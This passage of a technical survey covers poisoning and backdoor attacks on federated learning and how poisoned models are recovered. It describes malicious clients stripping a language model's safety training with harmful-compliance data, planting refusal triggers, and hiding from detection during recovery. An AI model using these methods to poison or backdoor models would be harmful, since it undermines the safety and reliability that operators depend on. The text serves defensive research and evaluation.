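Here $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^i$ are the saved model and the saved update of client $i$ in round $t$, and $\hat w_t$ is the model under recovery. The matrix $H_t^i$ describes the curvature of the client's loss between the two models. The formula is exact if $H_t^i$ is exact, but a neural network's curvature matrix is far too large to calculate, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that needs only a few recent pairs of differences.

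Suppose a model has a single parameter, which was 2.0 in round 50 of the original training, and a client's update in that round was 0.6. In earlier rounds, the client's update changed by 0.1 when the parameter changed by 0.2, so the estimated curvature is 0.5. If the parameter is now 1.5, the estimated update is $0.6+0.5\times(1.5-2.0)=0.35$.

Cao and colleagues tested the method mainly on handwritten digits, with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds. The schedule requires exact updates in about 222 of those rounds, or 11%, which fits the roughly 88% saving they report. In one test, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. Recovery and full retraining each reduced its success rate to 1% and left the model with a test error of 7%.

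This result depends on the estimates. When the server used only the exact rounds, the error after an untargeted attack was 61% instead of 7%. Replaying the saved updates without adjusting them gave a model little better than random guessing, since those updates were meant for a different model. Without the exact update every tenth round, the error rose to 37%.

The method moves work from the clients to the server, which needed up to 200 GB of storage in the experiments. For a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, Cao and colleagues calculate that the server would need about 100 TB if the model is ResNet-20, a small image classifier with roughly 270,000 parameters. A model with 100 million parameters would need about 40,000 TB. Saving individual updates is also incompatible with secure aggregation, which shows the server only their total. Anyone who later breaks into the server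 could use the saved updates to try to reconstruct private data.

Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered parameters stay close to the retrained ones. If no estimate is off by more than $M$, the distance between the two settles at no more than

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\approx\frac{2M}{\mu}$$

for a small learning rate $\eta$, where $\mu$ is the least curvature of the clients' losses. The proof assumes plain averaging, a bowl-shaped loss and the detection of every attacker. Neural networks don't meet the second condition, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

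### Pruning the parameters that attackers changed

Romandini and colleagues avoid the storage problem by using only the models that clients sent in the most recent round. The server averages the malicious clients' models and the honest clients' models separately. It then gives each parameter $j$ a score

$$s_j=\big(w_j^{\text{mal}}-w_j^{\text{hon}}\big)^2\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the parameter's value in the previous shared model. A high score marks a parameter that matters to the model and that the two groups have pushed to different values. In each convolutional or fully connected layer, the server sets the highest-scoring parameters of the honest average to zero. The honest clients then train for a few rounds to restore what the pruning has destroyed.

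As written, the formula would prune only positive parameters, because a negative $w_j$ makes the score negative. Romandini and colleagues say they aim to find parameters of large magnitude, so they probably used the absolute value.

Pruning removed 10% to 12% of parameters when the data was evenly distributed and 3% to 6% when it was uneven, since uneven data makes honest and malicious changes harder to separate. On CIFAR-10, pruning cut backdoor success from 73–93% to 2–5%, compared with 1–4% after retraining, and lowered test accuracy by at most two percentage points. In the label-flipping tests, the share of poisoned examples that the model gave the false label fell from 16–73% to 2–20%, within three points of the retrained model in each setting.

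Recovery took one to four rounds in all these tests, and retraining took 19 to 75. Romandini and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on recovery rounds by multiplying the retraining rounds by the pruned share and rounding up. The limit failed in one case, although they state that it held in all of them. With 20 clients, uneven data and 3% pruning, retraining took 75 rounds, so the limit was three, but recovery took four.

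The effect of pruning depends on which parameters are removed as well as how many. Pruning the same share at random left much of the backdoor in place. Pruning the parameters that were largest in the malicious models removed it, but the model then needed eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes didn't regain its earlier accuracy.

An attacker could exploit the reliance on a single round by training honestly in that round. The malicious clients' models would then look much like everyone else's, and the scores would point to the wrong parameters. In the experiments, the server always detected the malicious clients in a round when they were attacking.

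### Recovery without a server

Peer-to-peer learning has no central machine to store the history. *PDLRecover* adapts Cao and colleagues' estimates to this setting by dividing each update among the devices so that no device can read it.

The division uses Shamir's secret sharing. To split the number 7 between two neighbours, a device picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line $7+3x$. One neighbour receives the value at $x=1$, which is 10, and the other receives the value at $x=2$, which is 13. Together they can extend the line back to $x=0$ and find 7, but neither can do so alone. If many devices split their updates this way, their neighbours can add up the shares they hold and reconstruct the total without learning any single update.

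During recovery, each device calculates an estimate from its own shares, and the devices combine the results. *PDLRecover* justifies this by the linearity of the curvature estimate, but L-BFGS isn't linear in this sense. With one stored pair of differences, $w$ for the model and $g$ for the update, the estimated effect of the curvature on a vector $v$ is

$$\tilde Hv=\sigma v-\sigma\,\frac{w\,(w^\top v)}{w^\top w}+\frac{g\,(g^\top v)}{g^\top w},\qquad \sigma=\frac{g^\top w}{w^\top w}$$

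The last term contains $g$ twice in the numerator and once in the denominator. As a result, the estimates from two shares don't generally add up to the estimate from their sum, and the devices could reconstruct the wrong update.

On handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and smartphone movement data, accuracy nevertheless rose from about 50% before recovery to close to that of retraining. The experiments used 200 devices, with exact updates in the first and last 25 of 1,000 rounds and in every thirtieth round between, or about 8% of rounds. These frequent exact updates might have corrected the errors, or the simulation might have calculated the estimates from undivided updates. The attack was a backdoor, so the return of ordinary accuracy doesn't show that the trigger had stopped working. The description of the attack also mistakenly gives the target label for both image datasets as "birds", a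 class that neither dataset has.

### Reversing the attackers' recent updates

In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the poisoned model and try to undo the effects of the attack. Their method, FAUN, needs the last ten updates from each attacker and a small set of clean examples that the server's operator has collected by hand.

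The server averages each attacker's ten updates to find the direction that attacker has been pushing the model. It then searches for a small change to this average that makes the model perform as badly as possible on the clean examples. The result represents the worst harm the attacker might have intended. For ten rounds, the server combines these directions with the honest clients' updates to cancel the attack. The honest clients then train alone.

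The published formula has a sign that contradicts this description. In ordinary training, the server subtracts the clients' gradients from the model, so undoing an attacker's contribution means adding it back. The formula subtracts it again, which would repeat the attack and move the model towards the worst parameters found in the search. The experiments may have used the correct sign, or the method may work by damaging the model so badly that honest training has to rebuild it. Romandini and colleagues tested an existing method, NoT, that deliberately damages a model by reversing the signs of some parameters. It also removed backdoors, but usually needed many more recovery rounds.

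In its reported results, FAUN raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.3% to 82.2% after an untargeted attack, compared with 84.5% for retraining. It reduced backdoor success from 99.8% to 0.5% on handwritten digits, from 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.2% to 2.7% on news articles. With retraining, backdoor success was 0.7% or less in each case.

The claimed saving in time is less certain. On handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues ran FAUN for 50 rounds, which took 124 seconds, and retraining for 200 rounds, which took 406 seconds. At that speed, retraining could have completed about 61 rounds in 124 seconds. Digits are easy to learn and clients passed over their data five times per round, so a retrained model might have been just as accurate by then, but Zhao and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

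Storing the attackers' last ten updates takes little space, but the server can't identify the attackers in advance. It must therefore keep the last ten updates from every client or start recording only after an attack is suspected.

### How the methods compare

Rounds are a poor measure of effort because the work in a round varies widely. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a client trained on one batch of 32 images per round, whereas in the other tests it went through all its data up to five times per round. The table therefore converts rounds into passes over each client's data. Its figures come from backdoor tests on handwritten digits for FedRecover and FAUN, and on CIFAR-10 for FedUP.

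| | FedRecover | FedUP | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server stores | Every model and update | Models from the last round | Attackers' last ten updates |
| Extra data | None | None | Small clean set |
| Passes over client data | About 12 | 3–9 | 250 |
| Passes for retraining | About 107 | 69–168 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | Close to retraining | At most 2 points below the poisoned model | 0.5 points below retraining |
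| Backdoor success afterwards | 0–1% | 2–5% | 0.5% |

FedUP has the best combination of low storage and little client work, but the evidence comes from federations of at most 20 clients. Each figure in the table also comes from the team that invented the method. When Zhao and colleagues tested FedRecover, its accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of retraining. The gap may be because their clients took many training steps per round, while FedRecover's formula assumes that an update is the gradient at a single point.

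FedRecover also took longer than retraining in that test, at 744 to 790 seconds compared with 406. A simulation on one machine includes all of the server's computation time but not the delays and battery use of real phones, which FedRecover is meant to reduce.

None of the four methods uses synthetic data. Three need no extra examples, and FAUN uses a clean set of collected examples. A server without collected examples might generate a clean set, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this or examine how errors in the clean set would affect the result.

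### When some attackers remain

All four methods need a list of malicious clients from some other method, so they cannot start recovery if an attack evades detection. *PCDM*'s diffusion attack evaded most of the detection methods it was tested against.

The server is more likely to have an incomplete list of attackers than no list at all. Cao and colleagues let the server miss some of the 20 attackers in an untargeted attack. The recovered model stayed about as accurate as a retrained one, except under plain averaging, where it fell behind once the server missed 40% or more of the attackers. However, the retrained model was also trained with the missed attackers as clients, so matching its accuracy doesn't mean that the recovered model was free of their influence. Missed attackers can do harm even in rounds when the server doesn't contact them, because it estimates their updates from the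 malicious ones they sent before.

The opposite mistake, flagging honest clients as attackers, seems less serious. Wrongly flagging up to half of the honest clients made little difference to how FedRecover compared with retraining. Romandini and colleagues tested a server that mistakenly removed one honest client and left the attackers in place. After two to five rounds of recovery, test accuracy was no more than two points lower than before. They didn't test removing only some of the attackers. Their method would treat the missed attackers as honest, so the two averages would be more alike and the missed attackers would take part in the repair.

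*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces BadUnlearn, an attack on the recovery process. Some malicious clients behave honestly during the original training, so the server has no reason to remove them. When the server asks for exact updates during recovery, these clients send updates designed to keep the new model close to the poisoned one.

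The test used handwritten digits and 100 clients. The server had removed 20 attackers, but 16 of the 80 remaining clients were hidden attackers, so the attacker controlled 36% of the original clients. The table shows the test error after an untargeted attack on the original training.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover, no hidden attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (distance), BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (direction), BadUnlearn |
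|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

The errors under BadUnlearn are close to those of the original poisoned models, which were 23%, 41% and 20%, so the recovery had achieved almost nothing. In another test, the attackers had planted a backdoor during the original training, and BadUnlearn kept the backdoor's success rate at 98% under plain averaging. An older untargeted attack did little harm when the hidden attackers used it during recovery. With BadUnlearn, FedRecover's error rose from 12% to 89% as the hidden attackers' share of the remaining clients rose from 5% to 50%.

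UnlearnGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues, keeps the same full history as FedRecover but requests an exact update from a client only when the estimate of that update looks wrong. The first version accepts an estimate if it is no further from the client's recent saved updates than those updates are from one another. The second version compares directions instead, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

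The published rule for the second version accepts every estimate. An estimate passes if its highest similarity to any saved update is no greater than the highest similarity among the saved updates, which is always 1 because each update is identical to itself. Under this rule, the server would contact no client after the first five rounds, and the hidden attackers would have almost no chance to act. But errors of 6% to 9% would be surprising if the server had used only estimates, because FedRecover's error rose to 37% without its periodic exact updates. Wang and colleagues may have tested a different rule from the one they published.

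The proof doesn't explain the defence's success either. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, that the estimates have limited error, and that the server detected all malicious clients during the original training. BadUnlearn relies on malicious clients that the server has not detected, so the proof doesn't cover it. The bound is also the same as FedRecover's, and FedRecover failed under this attack.

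Wang and colleagues didn't test full retraining against BadUnlearn. Hidden attackers would take part in every round of full retraining but only about a ninth of the rounds in FedRecover, so retraining might give them more influence over the new model.

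## Repairing a poisoned model by further training

Unlearning methods need a list of attackers. A server without one can instead train the poisoned model further on data it trusts, which corrects the errors that this data exposes, whoever caused them. But the server must get correct examples of the task from elsewhere, because the clients do not share theirs.

### Five extra rounds on clean photographs

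The 2023 grapevine experiment tested the simplest form of this repair. After the clients had finished, the server trained the model for five more rounds on a small set of correctly labelled leaves from all four classes. The targeted attack had caused the model to classify 58% of blighted leaves as healthy. The repair eliminated this error without changing the results on the other classes. After the untargeted attack, the repair raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

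The experimenters describe this second result as a return to the accuracy of an unattacked model. But the attack had lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points, so a gain of 12 would recover less than half of that. Either the figures come from different runs or the recovery was incomplete.

The server's set was half the size of "the clients' datasets", which probably means half of one client's. The seven honest clients, out of ten, would then hold 14 times as many photographs as the server, and their contribution would still be valuable. If the phrase means half of all the clients' data together, the server might hardly need the clients. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the server's photographs alone, which would have shown how much the federation added.

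### Language models: generated data on both sides

Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good answers, so that it follows ordinary instructions and refuses dangerous ones. Organisations that don't want to share such pairs can train the model by federated learning. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) showed how malicious clients can undo the model's safety training, and how a server can repair the damage without identifying those clients.

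The malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Publicly available safety datasets contain such pairs as examples of what to avoid, and an ordinary language model can automatically generate more of them. The clients otherwise follow the training procedure, so the attack is data poisoning.

Ye and colleagues used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and each client had 500 examples. The server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. The clients trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model.

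For harmful requests, the table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated safe. The honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The attack data came from an existing dataset or a language model.

| | LMSYS-Chat, existing attack data | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack data | WildChat, existing attack data | WildChat, generated attack data |
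|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain mean | 26.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Attack, best of six defences | 27.9% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Repair with another model's output | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 72.5% |
| Repair with the poisoned model's own output | 72.9% | 72.7% | 57.7% | 62.1% |

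With the same number of examples, a model attacked with generated data had less than half the safety score of one attacked with existing attack data. The attacks barely reduced usefulness. On a ten-point test of ordinary requests, the attacked models scored 4.1 to 4.5, compared with 4.2 and 4.8 without an attack. An operator who tested only usefulness could easily miss the loss of safety.

### Why comparing updates failed

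Honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and differ only in the requests they use. When Ye and colleagues compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the malicious clients didn't form a separate group.

The main test also gave the six defences little chance of working. Krum compares each update with $n-f-2$ others, and with three updates per round and one expected attacker, that number is zero. In 18% of rounds, at least two of the three clients were malicious, so even a perfect majority rule would have chosen the malicious updates. But Krum did no better in federations of 50 and 100 clients, with safety scores of 11% and 14%.

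According to the abstract, the defences gave an improvement of no more than 4%. In the results, the largest gain was 5.8 points according to the judge and 15 points on a cruder measure based on typical refusal phrases. Neither gain brought the model close to its score without an attack.

### What the repair restores

After the last round, the server fine-tunes the shared model on 1,000 examples for 500 steps. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

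When another language model generated these examples, the repaired model scored higher than one that had never been attacked. The same fine-tuning raised an unattacked WildChat model from 43.3% to 74.6%, about the same score as the repaired models. "Recovery" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the repair is new safety training. On this test, that training hides or removes all signs of the attack.

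Repair by further training can also make the model less useful. With LMSYS-Chat, the usefulness score stayed at about 4.2. With WildChat, the repaired models scored 4.3 and 4.1, compared with 4.8 for the model that was neither attacked nor repaired. The unattacked model's score fell to 4.2 after the same repair, so most of this loss seems to come from the repair data.

The server has 1,000 examples, as many as two clients hold together, which again raises the question of what the clients contribute. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on generated examples alone. The resulting model was safer but less helpful than one trained on ordinary client data, so in this case the clients' data contributed helpfulness.

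The generated repair data beat the existing dataset by 40 to 65 points at equal size, but this is weak evidence that synthetic examples are better than real ones. The paper doesn't name the existing dataset or give the number of refusals in it. The generated requests may also have resembled the test requests more closely than the existing ones did. A fairer comparison would use the same requests in both datasets and change only the source of the answers.

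### Later attacks and defences

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes the reverse attack. Malicious clients train on refusals to discuss a chosen topic, and the shared model learns to refuse that topic too. In the experiment, refusals also made up 3% of each honest client's 500 examples, so the poison looks like ordinary safety training. To repair the model, the server's operator would need to train it on helpful answers about the affected topic, but doesn't know which topic that is. Adding more refusals, as in the repair by Ye and colleagues, would not correct the problem. When 20% of clients were malicious, the model's general helpfulness and safety also tended to fall, which would make the attack easier to notice.

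In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider poisoned examples scattered across all clients. Their defence filters individual examples because there is no malicious client to exclude.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) argues that updates can reveal this kind of attack after all. It applies a probe, a small classifier, to the clients' LoRA updates and reports that this filters out malicious ones effectively. Both findings could be correct, since the defences that Ye and colleagues tested mostly measure distances between updates, and a trained classifier can pick up subtler patterns. But if the probe is trained on examples of known attacks, it may miss a new one.

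### Real, generated and borrowed repair data

The best comparison of equal-sized repair sets comes from ordinary training on a single dataset. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers and repaired them with different kinds of clean data. Each repair set was 5% the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, they compared real images held back from training, synthetic images, and real photographs from another dataset, ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR-10's image size.

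The table gives accuracy after the repair, with the backdoor's success rate in brackets. The backdoor used a fixed mark as its trigger. Plain fine-tuning trains the model further. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model while searching for parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss. ANP removes suspicious neurons, and SAU searches for possible triggers and trains the model to ignore them.

| Repair method | Held-back real images | Synthetic images | Photographs from ImageNet |
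|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7% (1.9%) | 86.2% (3.2%) | 76.4% (1.7%) |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% (1.2%) | 87.8% (0.8%) | 79.7% (0.8%) |
| ANP | 89.0% (1.3%) | 88.4% (0.5%) | 82.7% (0.0%) |
| SAU | 86.8% (0.7%) | 88.5% (0.4%) | 79.9% (0.8%) |

Repairing the model with synthetic images instead of held-back real ones lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and with SAU the synthetic images did slightly better. Real ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. So whether the repair data fits the task matters much more than whether it is real. This helps a server only if it can obtain a generator that fits the clients' data as well as this one fitted CIFAR-10.

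The synthetic images matched the training data much less closely on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After repair using FT-SAM with these images, the classifier's accuracy was only 15.4%. Wei and colleagues then changed each synthetic image slightly until the poisoned model classified it more confidently, assuming that such images lie closer to the original training data. The same repair with the adjusted images left an accuracy of 39.6%, so the mismatch had lowered accuracy by at least 24 percentage points.

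A mismatch can also help. Some backdoors survived plain fine-tuning on images that the model had already seen, because it made few mistakes on them and so its parameters hardly changed. Unfamiliar images changed the parameters more and sometimes removed more of the backdoor, but they also lowered accuracy. The researchers' adjustment has the opposite effect, improving accuracy but sometimes removing less of the backdoor. With synthetic images, it slightly raised the backdoor's success rate under three of the six repair methods they tested, though no rate rose above 2%.

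Two studies of other kinds of model also found that synthetic data worked nearly as well as real data. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) used generated pairs of images and captions to remove a backdoor from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Accuracy was slightly lower than with real pairs. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) repaired backdoored diffusion models and found no significant difference between using real and synthetic images.

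### Distillation can pass the poison on

A server can also leave the poisoned model (the "teacher") unchanged and use distillation to pass its knowledge to a new model (the "student"). If the server shows the teacher only clean images, the trigger never appears, so the student has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to it. A server without images may use data-free distillation, in which it generates images or uses unrelated ones.

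Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, found that this shortcut can bring the backdoor back. One method they tested, called ZSKT, trains a generator to find images $x$ on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most:

$$\max_x\; D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. Training the generator to increase this difference is normally efficient, because the student learns most from images on which it doesn't yet match the teacher. But a backdoor the student hasn't learned also creates a large difference, for example when a mark in the corner makes the teacher classify a dog as an aeroplane while the student still classifies it as a dog. Training therefore pushes the generator towards images that contain something like the mark, and the student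 then learns the teacher's wrong answer.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked in the teacher and in students trained in two ways on CIFAR-10. The clean set contained 10,000 real images.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, generated images | Student, clean real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid pattern in a corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Second image blended in | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
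| Wave pattern across the image | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Five of the ten triggers tested kept a success rate above 50% in the student trained on generated images. Triggers spread across the whole image often stopped working, although the blended-image trigger mostly still worked. When the student was trained on clean real images, no trigger had a success rate above 18%.

The teacher's answers alone can pass a backdoor to the student, even when no poisoned model helped to make the images. When Hong and colleagues distilled with patches cut from one large photograph, the watermark and the grid pattern still worked in the student nearly every time. A defence that suppresses suspicious images and then trains the student against possible triggers lowered the backdoor's success rate after ZSKT to at most 33%, but also reduced accuracy by 3 to 11 points.

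A clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student either. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) altered images so that a clean teacher gave them the attacker's label, and also added a trigger to them. The student learned to associate the trigger with that label. This is one possible explanation for the puzzling result in Bi and Li's experiments, where clients' clean models should have corrected the poisoned images on the server.

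Such images can come from a downloaded generator. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes diffusion models that draw the requested object correctly but hide a trigger in images of the target class. The labels are correct, so checking images against labels does not reveal the trigger. A server that uses these images to remove a backdoor from its model could install a new one in the process.

Ye and colleagues took a related risk when they had the poisoned language model write its own repair data. They added a warning to each harmful request, and the model could still refuse when warned. The repaired model was 10 to 24 points less safe than one repaired with another model's output, but far safer than before the repair. A server facing a hidden trigger can't add an equivalent warning because it doesn't know what to warn about.

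### Backdoors that return

All the repairs above count as successful when the measured errors disappear. Several studies apply a harder test by briefly training the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and comparing it with a model that never had the backdoor. If the repaired model relearns the backdoor much faster than the other model learns it, the repair had suppressed the backdoor but left most of it in place.

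*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that models repaired by existing methods regained high attack success rates within a few epochs (passes over the data). Models without a backdoor did not, and neither did models repaired with correctly labelled images that carried the real trigger, but that repair requires knowing the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) confirmed that most repairs can be reversed this way. Its own method resisted reversal, as did one other method against some common triggers.

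*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports the most extreme case. Removing part of a LoRA adapter's parameters lowered a backdoor's success rate from high levels to zero, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. An adapter without the backdoor stayed at zero after the same training. This shows that a success rate of zero doesn't prove a backdoor is gone, but it doesn't directly measure how well fine-tuning erases one, because the repair involved no further training.

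Plain fine-tuning may not fully remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted one in a retriever, the part of an AI search system that selects documents. Up to 30 epochs of training on 27,500 clean examples left a large gap between the system's performance on ordinary queries and on queries with the trigger. According to *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), fine-tuning can fail because backdoored models tend to settle in narrow low points of the loss, and ordinary training rarely moves them out. Training harder on a small clean set may also make the model overfit to that set and become less accurate, as *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes.

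These tests matter more in a federation than in ordinary training because the attackers are still taking part. If the server repairs the current model and then resumes normal rounds, attackers it hasn't identified can supply the poisoned examples that bring a backdoor back. The backdoor might return more slowly than in the tests above, which don't simulate the honest updates that would dilute those examples. *TriGuard-FL* corrects low-trust updates before averaging to limit such damage, but this doesn't retrain an already poisoned model.

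Repairing the model after the last round, as Ye and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem but leaves others. Whoever receives the model may fine-tune it again, and fine-tuning can weaken safety training even without malicious data. An attacker can also adjust the trigger to suit the repaired model without access to training. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), adjusted triggers succeeded at least half the time in half of the tests on the repair method the paper proposes.

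Further training most dependably repairs errors that appear on ordinary inputs, such as blighted leaves called healthy or harmful requests answered in full. The server's examples expose these errors directly, and a test on fresh examples can confirm that they have gone. Even for these errors, the evidence is limited, because neither the grapevine experiment nor Ye and colleagues resumed federated training after the repair. Neither planted a hidden trigger, so their repairs are also untested against the kind of damage that further training is most likely to miss.

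## Evidence from deployed systems, practitioners and incidents

Most of the experiments so far simulate a small federation in which attackers control at least a tenth of the clients. Whether the results apply to a real system depends largely on how many devices an attacker could control and how often the server would pick them. Shejwalkar and colleagues made the main attempt to set these numbers at the scale of a working system.

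### The cost of controlling many phones

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so even a quarter of them would be 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could afford this, since even a cheap phone costs about $25. A model poisoner must also break into each phone's operating system, evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and rewrite the malicious code whenever Google changes the training software. Anyone with these skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords.

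At $25 each, 0.1% of a billion phones would cost $25 million. However, Google trains Gboard's language models on separate populations of devices, grouped by language and location, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). If one of these populations contained a million phones, 0.1% would be 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000. The 0.1% estimate may therefore be sensible for a widely spoken language but too low for one with few speakers.

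Newer attack papers still assume that attackers control larger shares of clients. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware on genuine phones could give an attacker a significant proportion of clients, and Xie and colleagues assume one fake client for every five genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the operator already blocks fake devices. The disagreement is mostly about how well such checks work, and operators are in the best position to measure that.

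### Attacks at production scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three public datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (shopping records). The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round and took the plain mean of their updates.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
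| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The data poisoners flipped labels on as many examples as possible. When they ran out of examples, they made more by adding random noise to copies of existing ones and flipping the copies' labels, a crude form of synthetic data. Each malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 false examples in the main tests, while an average honest client had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. But data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most two points in the table.

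Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that large federations of phones are highly robust in practice, even with the plain mean. The results support this for untargeted data poisoning, although the exact losses are uncertain. The table's figures come from the paper's introduction, which puts the FEMNIST loss at 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning. The results section gives about 5 and 2 points. In a later test with the same amount of false data per client and up to 1% malicious clients, the paper describes the loss from data poisoning as negligible. The 0.01% figure for CIFAR-10 can't describe a fixed group of compromised devices, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

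The conclusion is much less secure for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the model's highest accuracy during training with and without the attack, so a model that an attacker ruins in round 300 keeps its earlier score. This measure is reasonable if the operator tests every version and releases the best one, but an operator without good test data may not know which version is best.

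The number of devices per round matters too. If a share $M$ of all devices is malicious and the server draws $n$ of them, the probability that a round includes at least one attacker is about

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

If 0.01% of devices are attackers and each round draws 50 devices, the chance that a round includes an attacker is 0.5%, so the first attacker appears after about 200 rounds on average. By then, the model may have learned most of what it can. But according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, real systems draw up to 5,000 devices per round, which raises the chance to 39%. They also note that a single model poisoner can ruin the plain mean with one enormous update. With 5,000 devices per round, this would probably happen within the first few rounds.

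Larger rounds don't make data poisoning more dangerous. If 0.1% of devices are attackers and each round includes 5,000 devices, almost every round has an attacker, but the average is only about five, and thousands of honest devices outweigh them.

### Two cheap limits

An operator can clip enormous updates to a maximum length. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with this limit, neither data poisoning nor model poisoning lowered accuracy by more than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Checking an update's length takes very little computation, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates in full, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 devices.

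The second limit is a cap on the number of examples that each device may use. More false examples produce a larger and more harmful update, so Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend the cap as a simple defence against data poisoning. An attacker who can only change files can't switch it off. The cap would also limit honest clients that try to outweigh attackers by generating large amounts of data.

### Where the reassurance stops

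Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with advanced defences. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, 8 model poisoners succeeded. They made up 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning. Data poisoning took 400 attackers to achieve the same result, or 0.5% of participants, which is five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate for that attack.

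Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 banks or hospitals whose customers or patients supplied some false data. The attack had no effect, whether the false data was spread over all the organisations or concentrated in one. They did not test model poisoning by an organisation itself, arguing that contracts and the threat of prosecution make it unlikely. That argument is plausible for banks, but a contract doesn't prevent a careless supplier or a dishonest employee from corrupting a whole hospital's labels.

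The argument doesn't apply to peer-to-peer learning. A phone in a large federation shares each round with thousands of randomly chosen devices, whereas a peer may combine models with the same few neighbours every time. If a peer has four neighbours and one is malicious, that neighbour can have a fifth of the weight in the peer's average, however large the network is. An open network may also have no contracts and no operator to check the devices.

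### Re-evaluations since 2025

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that only 24% tested federations with very many devices, about half used evenly distributed data, and about 40% used simple attacks. Two of the five researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so this review isn't an independent check of that paper's conclusions.

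Their largest experiment used text from the website Stack Overflow and treated each of its roughly 342,000 users as a client. The server drew 50 clients per round to train a language model. Model poisoning did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious, but had no effect on the plain mean below 2%. (Elsewhere, the paper puts this threshold at 5%.)

With 2% attackers, about 64% of rounds would include at least one, so lucky sampling can't explain the result. The type of attack and the way the server applied the updates are more likely explanations. The attack was a standard one whose updates may not have been very large, and the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the averaged update before changing the model, which can reduce the effect of an oversized one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that plain averaging would withstand the worst update an attacker could send.

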